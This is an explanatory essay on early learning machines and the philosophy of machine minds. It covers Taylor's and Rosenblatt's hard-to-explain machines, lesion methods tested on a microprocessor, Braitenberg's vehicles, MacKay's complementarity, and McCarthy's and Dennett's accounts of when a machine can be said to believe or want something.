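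Grey Walter based his learning circuit, CORA, more closely on animal experiments. He modelled it on the dogs of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, which learned to salivate at a sound that regularly came before food. If CORA repeatedly received two signals in quick succession, and only the second normally caused a response, it learned to respond to the first alone. Like the dogs, it needed occasional reminders to keep the association. When CORA was connected to a tortoise, the tortoise could learn to respond to a whistle as it did to a flash of light. CORA got little attention, partly because it was a box on a bench. Although the tortoises got a great deal of attention, most scientists dismissed them as toys for nearly thirty years.

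### Wilfred Taylor's learning machine

Wilfred Taylor of University College London (not Richard Taylor, the critic of cybernetics) built learning machines out of electronic nerve cells. One of them is now an example of a machine its own builder could not explain. The story appears in an article in The Conversation and comes from an interview Cowan gave in the mid-1990s for *Talking Nets*, a collection of interviews with neural network researchers.

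In 1956, when he was in his early twenties, Cowan had visited Taylor. He remembered "a huge bank of apparatus" that Taylor had spent several years building and playing with, without a theory or a computer. The machine seemed to learn associations and recall them. Cowan asked how it worked, could not get an explanation, and decided that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on". He wondered whether there was something fishy about the machine, and added that one still could not quite understand how it worked from the published papers.

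This is one visitor's judgement, given about forty years later, and there is no record that Taylor agreed with it. But Cowan also named Taylor among the people who had inspired him that year, and credited him with "one of the very first learning machines", in a 2006 conversation that Husbands (2008) published as *An Interview with Jack Cowan*. Derksen named Taylor as one of the first two people to publish an electronic model of a nerve cell.

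Taylor's own publications explain a good deal. By 1959 Taylor could say what the parts of a pattern-recognition machine were, what each group of them did, and how the machine acquired its categories. *Pattern recognition by means of automatic analogue apparatus* (Taylor, 1959) describes a basic circuit that shares many essential characteristics of nerve cells, and a machine in which signals from a pattern pass through several functional circuits in a definite order. The operator sets up the machine by presenting samples of each type of pattern with a signal that identifies the type, and a special unit stores the information.

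*Machine to copy brain's methods* (Panorama, 1960) describes a larger machine, a computer with about 4,000 valves that Taylor was building to test theories of how the brain learns. It was to look at letters through photocells and name them through a loudspeaker. Its memory would be spread over an enormous number of possible routes and signal strengths. It might confuse Q with O at first, until repeated use of the circuits that responded to the Q's tail allowed it to tell them apart reliably. Counters throughout the apparatus would record how long it took to "make up its mind" and the strength of its "convictions". Taylor could have known the rule by which every connection changed and still have been unable to say, after weeks of practice, which combination of routes separated the two letters.

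The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the same gap in his own learning machine, the perceptron, which started with random connections. In a passage that the National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* reprinted in 1961, he granted that one could in principle write out a complete logical equation for any particular perceptron. But two perceptrons that performed identically would probably have totally different equations. He thought the statistical rules for connecting the parts came closer to specifying what mattered. Lillicrap and Kording later made much the same complaint about modern networks. Rosenblatt's rules partly solve the problem, because they explain why such machines work in general, but they don't explain why a particular machine has just classified a Q as an O.

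The Conversation goes further, arguing that researchers pursued the unknowable as a fundamental part of these systems from the start. It cites David Rumelhart's memory of building network models with Jay McClelland in the late 1970s, when they tinkered for long hours and still did not know why the models worked or failed. These cases are good evidence that builders often lacked an explanation, but not that they wanted to lack one. Taylor was building his large machine to test theories of the brain, and had planned to fill it with counters to find out what it was doing.

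### Removing a part to find its function

One way brain researchers tried to work out what a region did was to study patients with damage to it. If an injury to one region left a patient unable to speak, they inferred that the region was for speech. The British psychologist Richard Gregory criticised this inference in a 1961 essay, *The brain as an engineering problem*. He pointed out that removing any one of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but that does not mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. Gregory complained that physiologists had made this mistake when they named "suppressor regions" in the brain.

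In a recorded interview for Web of Stories, he explained why the inference fails. A radio without the resistor is a different system, in which every remaining part works under changed conditions, and the howl is something this new system does. Typically, the resistor had helped to hold an amplifier's strength steady, and without it some of the output leaks back to the input and builds up into a tone. From the label "howl suppressor", one can correctly predict that the radio will howl without the resistor, but not tell what the resistor does while the radio is playing music.

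Gregory thought that removing parts can be informative, but only if the researcher already knows, at least roughly, how the machine works. The thermostat repairer can locate a fault by joining two wires by hand because the repairer already knows that the mercury tube is a switch. Someone without this knowledge would learn only that touching the two wires together makes the house warm. This is a problem for brain researchers because they are still trying to find out how the brain works in general terms.

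The obvious defence is that researchers compare many injuries, record from healthy brains, trace the connections and combine the results, so errors in one method might cancel out. This was hard to check in 1961 because nobody had an independent account of the brain to compare the results with.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon and worked out the complete wiring diagram, with 3,510 transistors. From this they had built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of running.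 Jonas and Kording treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the processor.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Some losses stopped all three games, some stopped none, and some stopped only one, because each game needs different operations during its start-up. Each transistor is a switch in a small circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, so a researcher who followed the usual reasoning and called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. With a fourth game, the list of transistors whose loss stopped only one game would have been different.

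Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switching as the firing of a nerve cell and compared it with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. Several transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, as cells in the visual brain are to particular sights, although no transistor has the job of representing brightness. Adding up activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that resembled brain waves. A statistical method that reduces the activity to a few underlying patterns did better, since some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. But they could recognise these matches because they already knew that the chip had a clock and a memory signal.

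The researchers had hoped to recover the account that an engineering student learns. In that account, the processor has registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions, and each of these is made of smaller circuits, which are made of transistors. None of the methods produced this account, even though the data were far more complete than any that neuroscientists have from a brain. This is evidence that better recordings alone will not be enough to explain the brain.

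The result may not fully carry over to brains because, as Jonas and Kording acknowledged, a processor differs from a brain in many ways. Engineers designed the processor, a single clock drives it, and its transistors are nearly all alike, while a brain evolved and contains many types of cell. A brain can also keep working after losing many cells, whereas a chip may fail after losing one transistor. Some of these differences could make the brain easier to analyse. For example, if each type of cell does one kind of job, researchers could use cell types as clues to function, which they can't do with nearly identical transistors.

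The experiment was also narrow. The processor only started up three games, which is like studying an animal in three fixed situations. A researcher who could write new programs for the chip, including one that only added pairs of numbers, would have had a much better chance of finding the adding circuits. This limits what the study shows about good experimenters, but its criticism of the lesion method still holds, because the Donkey Kong transistors look just like findings that researchers publish.

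*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* accepts the idea of testing methods on a known system, but proposes using trained networks instead of a processor. They are more like brains, and researchers can still observe and alter every part of them. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag ran such a test on a small network that played an arcade game. Disabling its elements one at a time gave a biased picture of what each contributed. Disabling many different combinations revealed important details that the single removals had missed, because elements that can stand in for each other look unimportant when only one is missing. This is also a constructive reply to Gregory, although the method still measures only how much each element contributes to the score, and someone has to work out separately what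 the element does.

### Building downhill, analysing uphill

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a general reason to expect analysis to be hard. In *Vehicles* (1984) he imagined a series of small carts. An early one has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor speeds up the motor it is wired to. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. If the wires cross, the cart turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. In another pair of carts, light slows the motors down. The one with uncrossed wires approaches the lamp and stops facing it, and Braitenberg called this love.

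A beginner can design these carts in an afternoon, but a stranger who saw only their movements would probably propose something more elaborate than two wires. Braitenberg called this "the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Invention is easier partly because the builder starts from a known mechanism, which has only one behaviour to work out. An observer has to infer the mechanism from the behaviour, and Braitenberg argued that nobody can do this exactly without opening the box, because different mechanisms can behave identically. He added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

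The law holds well for machines whose builder chose every connection. It fits Taylor's and Rosenblatt's machines less well, because their builders chose a procedure that then set the connections. Such a machine may be easy to build, but its builder must then analyse it like everybody else, though with access to every part.

The law also explains why building a working model reveals little about the animal. Derksen admitted in 1964 that gaps in the data left designers of electronic nerve cells free to guess, so the existing models differed. If several different circuits produce the right signals, at most one of them can match the real cell in every respect. Psychologists today face the same difficulty if they define understanding as the ability to build, a definition Thompson considers in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Thompson gives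 the case of a network that learns to classify everyday sounds. Its internal activity may predict activity in the hearing regions of the brain better than any hand-designed model. Critics reply that this replaces one black box with another, since nobody designed the network's features or yet knows what they stand for. Thompson answers that whether something is a black box depends on the question being asked, and that with a fully visible network one can at least begin to ask what the features are.

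Imitating a brain closely does not by itself explain how it works. Rosenblueth and Wiener had remarked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one, but a second cat explains nothing about the first. Derksen had a more practical way to narrow down the possible circuits. He gave his electronic cell an extra terminal that supplied the same kind of reading as a fine electrode inside a living cell, so that comparing the two readings would expose a circuit with the right output but the wrong internal signals. The frog's eye contains cells that respond to small moving objects, and he suggested inventing several networks that could produce this response, then eliminating them one by one through experiments on the frog.

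## Do mental and mechanical descriptions compete?

Grey Walter could explain everything his tortoise did by its valves, relays and motors, which seems to leave nothing for the word "chose" to describe. People have the same worry about themselves, because physiologists kept finding physical causes for bodily movements, and if those causes are complete, it is hard to see what a person's decisions contribute. Donald MacKay, a University of London physicist and member of the Ratio Club, thought this worry rested on a mistake about language. *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953) gives the fullest early version of his answer. He presented the paper in November 1952 as a talk to the Victoria Institute, a Christian society for science and philosophy, and the printed text includes the audience's objections and his replies.

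MacKay wrote of "artefacts" rather than "machines" because many people took "machine" to mean something that carries out its designer's purposes and cannot have its own. He did not want to settle the question by definition.

### A machine that picks the next word

MacKay started from negative feedback, which lets an artefact act as if it had a purpose. To let it reason as well, a designer can encode each fact as a binary number whose digits answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The artefact can then deduce one fact from others by arithmetic. But two identical artefacts of this kind with identical information would always do the same thing, and most people suppose that human beings are different.

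MacKay therefore tried starting with disorder and adding purpose to it. He imagined a large typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word. Left alone, it punches keys at random and produces gibberish. Now suppose that it weights the odds of each key according to the words it has just printed, much as a cheat loads a die. After "eaten my", words for food become far more likely than words for things nobody eats. In modern notation, the machine picks each word w with probability

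P(w | the words before w)

MacKay thought that supplying all these odds by hand would take an enormous amount of work. Even if only the last two words count, there are 5,000 × 5,000, or 25 million, possible pairs, and each needs odds for 5,000 next words, which makes 125 billion numbers.

He proposed that the machine find the odds itself, by a kind of natural selection. Someone could sit beside it, as one would with a child, and signal whether each string of words made sense. The signals would raise the odds of meaningful strings and lower the odds of the rest. In principle, the machine could also get its corrections from a large enough supply of ordinary English text, without a teacher. If it also received information about its surroundings, what it printed could become relevant as well as meaningful.

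MacKay meant the example to show that ordinary physical parts can produce behaviour that is neither fixed in advance nor merely random, and he did not propose to build it. He thought it would be much simpler to work below the level of words, with a small set of basic symbols, and that an artefact as complex as the brain, with its roughly ten billion elements, was quite impracticable. In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, the summary of a talk from November 1950, he had already described choices that are statistically reasonable but unpredictable one by one.

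O. R. Barclay, in the 1952 audience, objected that this was only freedom from logical constraint, a small and negative part of free will. MacKay granted that no observation could compel anyone to credit an artefact with free will, but added that the same is true of another human being.

### Can an artefact pass every test?

MacKay's boldest claim was that an artefact could in principle meet any test for mental attributes that we can specify. An exact test has to state which behaviour, inside or outside the artefact, would count as a pass. In his view, such a statement amounts to a specification for a mechanism that behaves that way. Anyone who insists that no machine will ever do X must therefore either describe X, which gives engineers something to build, or admit to having no test.

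The claim holds for a test that consists of a finite list of questions and acceptable answers, because a machine could store the answers, though the store might be enormous. If an examiner asks 20 questions in a row, each from a stock of 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰ possible interviews, a number with 61 digits. The claim is too strong for open-ended tests, because being able to describe a result doesn't always mean that a machine can be built to produce it. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can work out, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. That task can be specified in one sentence, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a test that people pass and machines fail, since there is no reason to think that people can do it either.

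H. Martyn Cundy thought the claim was true but trivial, because one could record everything that happened to a real person and play it back. MacKay replied that behaviour includes dialogue, and that Cundy would be disappointed if he asked the artefact a question and heard a recorded answer to a different one.

MacKay's verdict on whether an artefact could be fully human was "not proven", because we may never understand people well enough to list everything it still lacks. He thought the obstacle was our limited knowledge of psychology, not of machinery. He did not conclude that an artefact that passed every test would have a mind, but he warned that anyone who devised a strict test to exclude it might, in other people's eyes, fail the test too.

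### Who falls in love?

MacKay answered ridicule of the idea that a mass of wireless valves could fall in love by saying that a mass of nerve cells can't either. It is the person who is in love. Saying that the nerve cells are in love misuses the words, and so does denying it, because the denial treats the question as a sensible one.

For a machine, this means comparing like with like. The box of wires and valves corresponds to what a surgeon sees on the operating table, where love can't be observed either. Only the personality that someone meets in conversation with the artefact is comparable to a human personality. MacKay suggested that people who found this difficult should imagine the artefact as a correspondent, or "decently clothed in some fashion". He thought that if it was lifelike enough, personal language would be the only sensible way to describe meeting it.

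The argument removes a bad reason for denying that an artefact could love or think, but it does not give us a reason to believe that one does. We already accept that a human being is a person as well as a brain, but whether the artefact is also a person is in dispute. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) reproduces a chart from 1962 in which MacKay acknowledged this. The chart lists a brain and a person who thinks, hopes and fears on the human side, and wires and valves on the artificial side, with question marks where the person would be.

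### Algebra and ink

MacKay's main comparison was with an algebra problem on a page. One can describe the page completely as patches of ink or completely as algebra, though removing the ink would leave nothing. Neither description fills a gap in the other, and terms from one do not apply in the other, since a patch of ink has no square root. MacKay held that the mental and physical descriptions of what a person does are related in the same way. He called such descriptions complementary, a term he took from physics, where Niels Bohr had used it for the wave and particle accounts of light and matter.

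In 1955 he added the example of an advertising sign made of electric lamps, which Norman quotes. To find out why lamp 57 is out, we need an electrician. But if the sign displays a false statement, blaming the electrician is no use, because nothing is wrong with the lamps.

This is also why MacKay attacked the phrase "nothing but", as in the claim that the mind is nothing but a by-product of mechanism. He was willing to suppose that a mechanical account could cover everything observable, but he thought it was a mistake to infer that no other account could then be true. People who defended the mind by looking for gaps in physiology made the same mistake, because they assumed that a complete physical account would leave no room for the mind.

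The two languages belong to different points of view. An observer describes brain events that cause muscles to contract. The person acting speaks of deciding and intending, and MacKay thought that questions of responsibility belong in this language. If my arm jerks against my will, I can disclaim responsibility because I can truthfully say I did not mean to move it. The jerk's physical cause is not what excuses me, since deliberate movements have physical causes too.

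The drawback of this view is that a decision can't cause a movement in the way one brain event causes another. A decision may correspond to a whole pattern of brain events spread over time, so it need not come before the events it supposedly causes. MacKay advised anyone who still wanted to call the link "causal" to add an adjective that marked the difference.

Cundy objected that if mechanical causes fully explained his thoughts, he would have no reason to trust them. MacKay answered that a computer's conclusion is not the "product" of electrical causes, any more than algebra is the product of chalk. To show that the conclusion follows from the premises, we have to talk about logic, not circuits. MacKay's answer is right about whether an argument is valid, but less convincing about whether to trust the reasoner, because facts from one kind of description can be evidence about claims in the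 other. Suppose a valve burns out and the computer prints 2 + 2 = 5. We need arithmetic to know that the answer is wrong, but someone who knew about the valve would have good reason to doubt the next answer too.

### Ryle and Putnam

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had also argued, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that the traditional problem came from misusing words. His example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The visitor makes a category mistake by looking for one more building, when the university is the way the buildings and people are organised. Ryle thought that people make this mistake when they treat the mind as a hidden thing inside the body. M. H. Pirenne compared MacKay with Ryle in 1952, and Norman found ten pages of notes on Ryle, dated January 1952, among MacKay's papers. MacKay and Ryle differed over what mental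 words describe. Ryle thought these words mostly describe how people behave and are disposed to behave, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of his school generally had no faith in a science of behaviour. MacKay kept a separate language for the actor, who can know what he has decided without watching himself.

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically produces and that leads to wincing and a wish for relief. The same state could occur in nerve cells or silicon. MacKay also believed that the same personality could exist in copper or protoplasm, just as the same problem can be written in chalk or ink. But on Putnam's view, mental states are causes in the ordinary sense, and a mental description is false if the system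 has no inner states connected in the way the description implies. This makes mental descriptions easier to test than on MacKay's view. Critics reply that functionalism leaves out what pain feels like, and Putnam later gave it up.

### Wolfe Mays against thinking machines

In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays attacked Turing's proposal to replace that question with an imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Mays agreed with MacKay that we should not mix physical and psychological language. He complained that Turing wrote of machines doing homework and receiving punishments, which made Mays picture someone chastising a calculating machine on his knee.

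MacKay, however, wanted to use both mental and physical language for the same things. Mays allowed both for people but only physical language for machines. He justified the difference partly by the dictionary, which contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. This argument is weak because definitions change, and Mays himself suggested a new label, "robots", for devices that fell between people and ordinary machines.

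Mays's better argument is that how something is done matters as well as what is done. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin in a newspaper has not judged the horses. A machine might complete an intelligence test faster than a child by sorting through combinations, but Mays did not think anyone would seriously call it intelligent. He also held that a machine thinks only "by proxy", because its symbols are meaningless marks until a person interprets them.

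The example of the man with the pin is persuasive partly because he succeeds only once. If he picked winners every year and could discuss each horse's form, we would conclude that he was not using a pin. A wide enough range of behaviour is therefore evidence of how someone produces it, and MacKay's artefact was supposed to have that range. But this evidence is not conclusive, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

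MacKay later came somewhat closer to Mays's view. In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay (1985) pointed out that when Bill Bloggs plays Macbeth, there is only one person on the stage. A program that produces all its replies by following rules is also playing a part, so a satisfying exchange of messages with it is no evidence that anyone is there. He compared such an exchange to children meeting Santa Claus in a toy shop. He still left open whether an artefact that worked differently, settling some of its actions by internal physical trials as a slide rule does, could embody a conscious person. His argument is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of the two languages, because it lets a fact about the mechanism count against a mental description.

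### From a floating cork to a mind

At the 1952 meeting, Gordon Barnes imagined a series of machines, each behaving in a slightly more complex way than the one before. The series begins with a cork bobbing about its usual level on the water, continues with a thermostat, and ends with MacKay's artefact. Barnes thought MacKay had to either grant some mentality to everything, including the cork, or identify the point in the series where mental words begin to apply.

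MacKay replied that we can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without knowing how many hairs make a beard. This shows that a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, but it leaves part of Barnes's question unanswered. We agree that beards consist of hair and disagree only about how much is enough, whereas people disagree about what a thing needs more of to have a mind. One division near the bottom of the series is clear enough, since a thermostat acts on an error signal and a cork does not, but it would take a further argument to show that this difference has anything to do with minds.

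Barnes also doubted that people who knew the artefact was made of valves and wires would intuitively believe they were meeting a person. MacKay agreed that we don't deduce other people's experiences, but asked why the material of someone's body should matter.

### Choosing between descriptions

C. D. Curling accepted MacKay's conclusions but wanted to know how to decide which description to use. Physicists know when to speak of waves and when to speak of particles. MacKay had said that we use personal language for people because it makes more sense, and Curling asked whether that was enough. MacKay conceded that Curling had found the real problem, which was to develop rigorous ways of telling complementary statements from contradictory ones.

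By 1958, according to Norman, MacKay held that two complementary descriptions must refer to the same thing, and that each must be able in principle to account for all of it. They must also assert different things, and they must differ because the terms of each make sense only from a standpoint that excludes the other. The philosopher Peter Alexander had objected that if two descriptions cover the same features, one should translate into the other, and if they cover different features, neither is complete. MacKay answered that a flat plan of a solid object can include every point and still leave out the object's height.

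MacKay (1968), in *What Makes a Contradiction?*, used the example of two aircraft that reach the same spot on a radar screen without colliding. The reports seem contradictory only if we forget that the screen doesn't show height. He advised labelling every description with the standpoint from which it holds, as architects label plans and elevations. The example is convincing because we can check each aircraft's height separately. Without such a check, anyone caught in a contradiction could claim an extra dimension. MacKay guarded against this by requiring that experience support both statements. But people dispute whether experience supports the statement that an artefact is afraid.

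The philosopher Hugo Bedau (not the Bedau who wrote about the marble in a bowl) argued in *Complementarity and the Relation Between Science and Religion* (1974) that Bohr introduced complementarity to remove paradoxes physicists had already run into. Psychologists had no comparable paradox, Bedau argued, so applying the idea to mind and body was "arguably unmotivated". This is a fair objection to the borrowed term, but it weakens MacKay's broader claim less. He held that two different accounts of one thing can both be true, which the page of algebra illustrates without quantum physics.

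### Could a mental description turn out to be false?

In MacKay's view, mental and physical descriptions do not compete, but what an engineer finds inside a machine can still count against the claim that it wants or believes something. He wrote in 1955 that we must judge each description in its own language, but that something must be true in one language for something to be true in the other. In the case of the advertising sign, knowing the state of every lamp does not tell us whether the message is true, but if all the lamps are off, the sign is not displaying a message.

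We can therefore refute a mental description in two ways. The first is to use other evidence described in the same language. If someone says that an artefact wants to win at chess, but it resigns whenever it is ahead, that is evidence against the claim, whatever the mechanism. The second is to examine the mechanism. MacKay wrote in 1985 that brain science assumes a physical difference for every difference in conscious experience. If the same holds for artefacts, and an engineer can show that nothing inside a machine changed between noon and one o'clock, then the machine did not change its mind in that time. And if the engineer finds only a recording that says "I feel toothache", we have no reason to take the words as a report of pain.

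Mays would have called most of this evidence probable, not conclusive. He concluded that psychological and physical statements have only a statistical connection, because a patient can feel pain in a tooth even when the dentist finds nothing wrong with it. He argued that if we could translate one kind of statement into the other, the correlation would be perfect, which it plainly is not. But the imperfect correlation may only reflect how little anyone knew about the brain in 1952. Musical pitch, an example Mays took from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, suggests that even a perfect correlation would not be a translation. People had to recognise middle C by ear before anyone could discover that it corresponds to 256 vibrations a second.

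The general claim that an artefact is conscious still cannot be refuted. Norman reports that in 1962 MacKay set two conditions for using mental language. The thing must behave in the appropriate ways, and we must be able and willing to deal with it as one person deals with another. The first condition rules out many claims, such as that of Norman's imagined golfer, who says that her favourite club is petrified of water. We can reject this as a literal claim because the club does nothing that resembles fear. The second condition, however, depends partly on us. MacKay thought that people who still hesitated over an artefact that behaved in every way like a person suffered from "not a failure of evidence, but a failure of nerve". If so, two people could agree on every fact about the artefact and still disagree about whether it was conscious, and no further test would show who was wrong. Dennett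 and McCarthy avoided this difficulty for beliefs and goals by asking whether such words are useful for describing or predicting what a machine does.

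## When is it correct to say that a machine believes or wants something?

MacKay had asked whether an artefact could be a person. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, started with the smaller question of what a programmer tells us about a machine by saying that it believes a particular thing. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and refused to argue with anyone who objected that a machine must also do something else before it can have beliefs.

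McCarthy considered it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. He considered the statement useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. The most legitimate cases are often the least useful, because when we know a machine's workings completely, we can easily justify ascribing beliefs to it but don't need to.

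Even a programmer who has a program's complete text may need terms like "believes" and "wants" to describe it. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, and simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run someone's job, it may believe that the user has just had a turn or has used up a quota. A repairer can often test these guesses with little knowledge of the program's internals.

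Ascribing beliefs to a machine can suggest sensible places to look for a fault and still miss it, as McCarthy found at home. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

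McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, such as whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the sentence is in our language, not the thermostat's.

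McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to attribute these beliefs to thermostats in order to study them, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he did see one modest benefit, which is that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

It is less clear whether ascribing this belief to a thermostat passes McCarthy's own test. A person who thinks the room is too cold might complain or shut a window as well as turn up the heat, while the thermostat only signals the furnace. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold therefore gives us some of the information it would give us about a person, and McCarthy did not say how much is enough. His more careful answer describes what makes one set of ascribed beliefs better than another.

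### Judging a whole set of beliefs

If we know a machine's structure, we can write a rule B(s, p) that is true when the machine, in state s, believes the sentence p. McCarthy called this a first-order structural definition. It works for one machine at a time, and he thought no such rule could cover every machine. He therefore proposed a second-order structural definition, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. We can use this definition to criticise a proposed rule, but not to derive one.

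His criteria are loose. The beliefs we ascribe to a machine should include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change for good reason, such as an observation or a message. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. We may sometimes want to include beliefs about its own beliefs. We should ascribe only the beliefs needed to explain what it does.

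These criteria are of some use even for a tiny program. Suppose a heating program reads a thermometer every minute. It sends "on" below 69 degrees, "off" above 71, and nothing in between. Under McCarthy's rule, the program believes the room is too cold when the reading is below 69, too hot when it is above 71, and OK when it is in between.

A programmer's blog, *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), offers a rival rule, in which the thermostat believes that the room is too hot at anything above 70 degrees and too cold at anything below. Under this rule, our program at 70.5 degrees believes that the room is too hot and wants it to be OK, yet does not act on that belief, so McCarthy's rule is better. Another rival might add to McCarthy's rule that the program always believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo. This rule predicts the program's signals just as well, but the extra belief explains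 nothing, so the demand for economy rules it out. The same demand rules out ascribing any beliefs to a stone.

If several rules for assigning beliefs to a machine are reasonably good, McCarthy says that the machine believes a sentence in a given state only if it does under all of them. He expected these rules to differ little, and compared the search for them to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker never proves that a solution is unique, but almost never finds two that make sense unless the message is very short.

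The comparison is least reassuring for machines that do very little, since their behaviour is like a very short message. McCarthy also recognised that programs that store sentences explicitly and reason from them are a harder test of his criteria, because their designers know what the programs are supposed to believe. He granted that it would be embarrassing if a completely different set of beliefs met the criteria equally well.

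### Intentions in an approximate theory

McCarthy's other tool was definition relative to an approximate theory, which he used for words like "deliberate". He called a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different with different intentions. To apply this definition, we have to imagine changing only the machine's intentions.

A counterfactual is easy to judge in a simple theory. Suppose u depends on x, y and z, and that u is 3 when all three equal 1 and 5 when x is 2 and the others are still 1. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is plainly true. In the world, someone might object that whatever raised x would have raised y too. No single state of the whole world corresponds to changing x alone.

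McCarthy thought that ordinary judgements work in the same way. Two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil fell because of straight knees or badly placed weight. They can settle it by watching a film because they share a theory of skiing in which the knees can change while the placement of the weight stays the same. Likewise, we can say that the heating program would have stayed silent at 68 degrees if it had wanted a cooler room, because our theory treats what the program wants as separate from what it has observed.

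McCarthy warned that a concept defined within a theory may seem to vanish when we look at it too closely, for example by searching for "deliberate" among the states of a machine's circuits. He did not consider this an objection to the concept, because it was only ever precise within the theory. People can still reject the theory, but McCarthy was content to have separated that dispute from the technical one.

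### Dennett's three stances

Dennett had reached similar views some years earlier. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined playing chess against a computer and described three ways to predict its next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless for a whole game, and people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. Taking the design stance means predicting from what each part is for, on the assumption that it does its job. This fails if the machine is faulty. Taking the intentional stance means working out the most rational move, given the machine's goals and information, and expecting the machine to make it. This fails if the machine is faulty or poorly designed. This report calls the resulting descriptions mechanistic,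 functional and mental, respectively.

The choice between the three stances is practical. The same person can use the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction. Dennett remarked that anyone may refuse the intentional stance, but will then lose to the computer. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

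Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing beliefs to the computer explains and predicts what it does. He did not conclude that it really has beliefs, and he did not mind if people preferred to call them "belief-analogues". His definition covers only usefulness, one of McCarthy's two demands. McCarthy thought Dennett was too generous to the chess programs, which had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black's backward pawn might allow White to cramp Black's position, and this accounted for many of their weaknesses. A player who credited the computer with such thoughts would have predicted the wrong moves.

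Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, turned much the same idea into a level of engineering description. In *The Knowledge Level*, a 1980 address that he published in 1982, he added a level above the four that engineers already used, which describe a computer as a device, as circuits, as logic and as a program of symbols. At the knowledge level, a system has goals, actions and knowledge, and follows one law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The description leaves out how the system stores its knowledge, so two programs with nothing in common internally can be identical at this level. Newell considered the level real but seriously incomplete. For instance, when two actions would both serve the goal, the law does not determine which one the system will take.

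### When is a pattern of belief real?

Saying that beliefs are useful for prediction leaves open whether they exist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answered this question using rectangles of 900 black or white dots. A computer printed each rectangle as alternating black and white bars, then added varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a rectangle takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can instead state the rule for the bars and list the nine exceptions. Each exception takes ten bits to locate, so the list adds about 90 bits to the rule. The saving shrinks as the noise increases, and in the noisiest rectangle there is none.

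Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data points, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description may contain errors. Someone who uses it to bet on the next data point, and allows for its known error rate, will still make money.

To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off and change together in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step. With exactly two it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. A large enough arrangement, of about ten trillion cells, could act as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict it exactly by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out White's best move and predict the pattern of cells that represents it. The second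 prediction is riskier, but a person can make it in their head. Dennett argued that we avoid as much calculation when we expect someone to duck a brick without tracing the light to their eye. He thought a belief is as real as a centre of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open.

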